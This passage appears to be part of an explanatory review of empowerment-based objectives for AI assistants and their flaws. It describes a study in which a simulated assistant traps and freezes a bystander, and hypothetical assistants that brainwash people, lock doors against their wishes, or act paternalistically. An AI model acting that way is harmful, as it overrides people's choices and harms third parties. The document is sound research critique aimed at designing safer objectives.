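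A leader in a dead-end passage can reach few squares in the next few steps, so an assistant that looks only that far ahead treats going in as a mistake. With a longer horizon, the assistant can take into account that the leader can walk out again, so blocking the passage only reduces the number of squares the leader can reach. But a longer horizon didn't help every method. In the same tests, Du and colleagues' assistant left the passage open when it looked one step ahead and blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead.

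A longer horizon also doesn't help when the person can't come back, or doesn't want to. Du and colleagues grant that maximising empowerment is sometimes the wrong way to help, and a goal inside a one-way tunnel is an obvious case. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them.

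Critics of Cannell's argument mention tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. Cannell replies that many such people are exchanging one kind of empowerment for another. The tourists, for example, come home with knowledge and a good story. This reply works for some cases, but a protester may gain nothing personally from saving the tree. Cannell accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is a real sacrifice of long-term options for short-term pleasure. He suggests that the AI should learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term. This change is sensible, but it brings back some of the value learning that the proposal was meant to avoid.

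An AI could also increase people's options by changing the people. In Byrnes's example, an AI spends Monday either gathering resources for someone or brainwashing them to be hungrier for power. Either way, the person may have more options on Tuesday. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could make someone rich more easily by earning the money itself than by brainwashing them. That may be true, but the AI would still have a reason to change the mind of a person who planned to give all the money away.

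Empowerment also counts control that people can't use well. Suppose an assistant hands an airline passenger the controls of the plane. The passenger has high potential empowerment without knowing which actions would work, like the stranger at the locked computer. They may also have high effective empowerment, which the stranger lacked, because every movement of the controls changes the plane's course, even if the plane then crashes. A button that sends a person's savings to someone they don't know gives them as much control as one that pays the rent. An assistant that removed the first button to protect the person from a mistake would be relying on knowledge of what people want, which empowerment does not include.

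### When helping one person traps another

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies assistants that work for one person, the user, in a space shared with another, the bystander. A hospital robot that works for a nurse, for example, also affects patients and other staff. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who studies assistive robots, as saying that patients won't regularly use a device unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier.

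The researchers built a set of grids called Disempower-Grid. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and both can succeed. In the four main examples, they share a goal square, which they can occupy at the same time. In two of these, they have to touch a key first. They can't walk through each other or move the boxes. The researchers trained both simulated people alongside an assistant that acted at random, then fixed their behaviour and trained the assistant, which could not see their goals.

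They tried four objectives for the assistant. One was an estimate of the user's empowerment, and another was Du and colleagues' variance measure. The other two came from Franzmeyer and colleagues: the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's later state. All four calculations assumed that the user would move at random.

In the first grid, the assistant could push or pull the box next to it. The user started trapped in a corner by boxes. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked a hallway and shut the bystander in. The bystander had begun with more empowerment and reward than the user, and lost some of both as the assistant learned. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective didn't reward doing so.

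In the second grid, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In the third, it had no body and could move any box on the grid, and the bystander again lost empowerment. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more and more often, though it had no instruction to interfere with anyone. Freezing probably helped because a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the user's way. The bystander's loss was statistically significant in all four grids and under all four objectives.

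The researchers then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. In 106 of them, as the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box across. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so it came mainly from the layout. But all 110 versions had the same walls and narrow hallway, which the researchers had designed to allow this problem, so we can't infer from them how often it would happen in a real home.

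The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the two people's empowerment. With this goal, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts, ending an average of 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the others it ended 0.59% lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward was significantly lower than when the assistant worked for the user alone. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

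Yang and colleagues treat the user's loss as a serious drawback because helping the user is the assistant's main job. Some loss may be justified if it leaves the hallway clear. They also point out that the assistant would have to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded building.

### Adding up many people's options

An assistant that maximises the sum of people's empowerment scores values every doubling of someone's options equally. Suppose Ann has 1,024 options, or 10 bits, and Ben has 2, or 1 bit. Doubling either person's options adds 1 bit to the sum, so the assistant has no preference between the two. It would also take away Ben's only choice if doing so gave Ann 2 more bits.

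Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give more weight to people who have little power. If person h has an effective number of options Xₕ, the robot's reward at each moment is

U = −( Σ Xₕ^(−ξ) )^η

where ξ is at least 1 and η is greater than 1. To see how the sum works, set ξ = 1 and ignore η for a moment. Each person then contributes −1/X. Doubling Ann's options changes her contribution from −1/1,024 to −1/2,048, a gain of about 0.0005. Doubling Ben's changes his from −1/2 to −1/4, a gain of 0.25. The robot would therefore help Ben, and it would need an enormous benefit elsewhere to justify taking his last choice. The exponent η makes the robot reluctant to sacrifice people's power at one time for more power at another.

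A formula of this kind works only after someone has decided whom to include. Myers and colleagues note that a designer could aim the method at a single person, or reverse its sign to reduce a political opponent's empowerment. Cannell thinks an AI might count animals or even more abstract agents, depending on how broadly it recognises agency. He concedes that an AI empowering only a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction.

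The choice of formula also matters when the number of people can change. Each new person with some empowerment raises a plain sum but lowers the score under Heitzig and Potham's formula, because that formula adds a negative term for each person. If the designer removed people from that formula's sum when they died, a death would raise the score. The formula covers a fixed group of people, but a powerful assistant's decisions could affect who is born and who dies.

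### Measuring the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham also change what the robot measures for each person. They ask how likely the person would be to reach each of many possible goals if they tried, and define the person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability of reaching goal g and the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The robot does not try to guess which goal the person actually has. If the person can reach any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k bits, the same as empowerment in the deterministic case.

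The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable control counts for more than unreliable control. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Power can also be negative. On the fruit machine with eight random symbols, each symbol has a probability of 1/8, so the player's power over the symbol is log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits.

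This measure handles the airline passenger much better than empowerment does. Suppose the possible outcomes are eight airports and a crash, and a passenger at the controls would have a 1% chance of reaching any airport they aimed for. The only outcome they could reliably bring about is a crash, so their power is close to 0 bits. If a pilot will fly to whichever airport the passenger asks for, the passenger has 3 bits of power. The assistant should therefore leave the pilot in place and pass on the request.

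To estimate the probabilities, the robot needs a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, but makes some mistakes. The person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, based partly on social norms, and plans as if the robot will do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this pessimism realistic, but include it to give the robot a reason to make promises, such as to label its buttons correctly or to always respond to a certain command in the same way.

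The model can also encourage paternalism. People may choose better in some situations than in others, and the robot has an incentive to favour the situations where they choose better. It could do this by explaining things clearly, or by keeping someone away from a party where they might get drunk.

The measure also doesn't remove the problem of commitment. Suppose a person can visit any of four places each day, but one is a monastery that nobody may leave. The robot can lock the monastery's door, and it treats all four destinations as equally likely. With the door locked, the person has three options on each of two days, and the simplified score from the Ann and Ben example is −1/3 − 1/3 = −0.67. With the door open, the first day scores −1/4. The person then has a one-in-four chance of having only one option on the second day, so that day's expected score is −(¾ × ¼ + ¼ × 1) = −0.44. The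 total is −0.69, slightly worse than with the door locked, and more days would widen the gap. A robot that maximised this score would therefore lock the door, even if the person had always wanted to be a monk.

Heitzig and Potham want the robot to maximise their measure only "softly", choosing better-scoring actions more often without always choosing the best one. The robot would then sometimes leave the monastery open, and errors in the measure would do less damage. They conclude only that the objective might be beneficial, and safer than giving an AI a direct measure of human welfare to maximise.

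### Influence, revealed goals and success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this kind of power to empowerment through "goal revelation", the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

success floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually used ≤ empowerment

The success floor is a minimum level of empowerment, measured in bits, that rises with a person's ability to reach their goals. Anyone who reliably gets what they want must therefore have at least that much empowerment, but having a lot of empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person will get anything they want.

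These quantities can differ even in a simple case, such as a lift that serves four floors, where passengers are equally likely to want each one. If every button works, passengers always reach the right floor, and an observer who sees where they get out learns 2 bits about what they wanted. Now suppose someone rewires the lift so that each button takes passengers one floor too high, and the top button takes them to the bottom. An observer who knows the wiring still learns 2 bits, but as long as passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want, none of them gets there. Now suppose instead that the lift is stuck, but its panel can set the lights in the shaft in a million ways. Passengers have about 20 bits of empowerment over the lights, but which floor they want has no effect on anything.

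An assistant that maximised empowerment could therefore choose the lights, and one that maximised goal revelation would rate the working lift and the rewired one equally. Only a measure of success ranks the working lift higher in both comparisons. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

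A measure of success depends on the designer's list of possible goals, and the researchers warn that an assistant might exploit the choice of list. The goal also has to stay the same throughout the period the robot measures, and the estimates apply to real people only as far as the robot's model of their behaviour is accurate.

The success floor could also help an operator to monitor an assistant already in use. If people achieve what they are trying to do with probability p, and chance alone would satisfy them with probability q, the floor is

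p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If passengers reach the right floor 90% of the time and would reach it 25% of the time by chance, the figure is 1.37 bits. If a change to the assistant made the figure fall, the operator would have a warning that people might be losing power. To calculate it, though, the operator would need to find out what people had been trying to do, for example by asking them.
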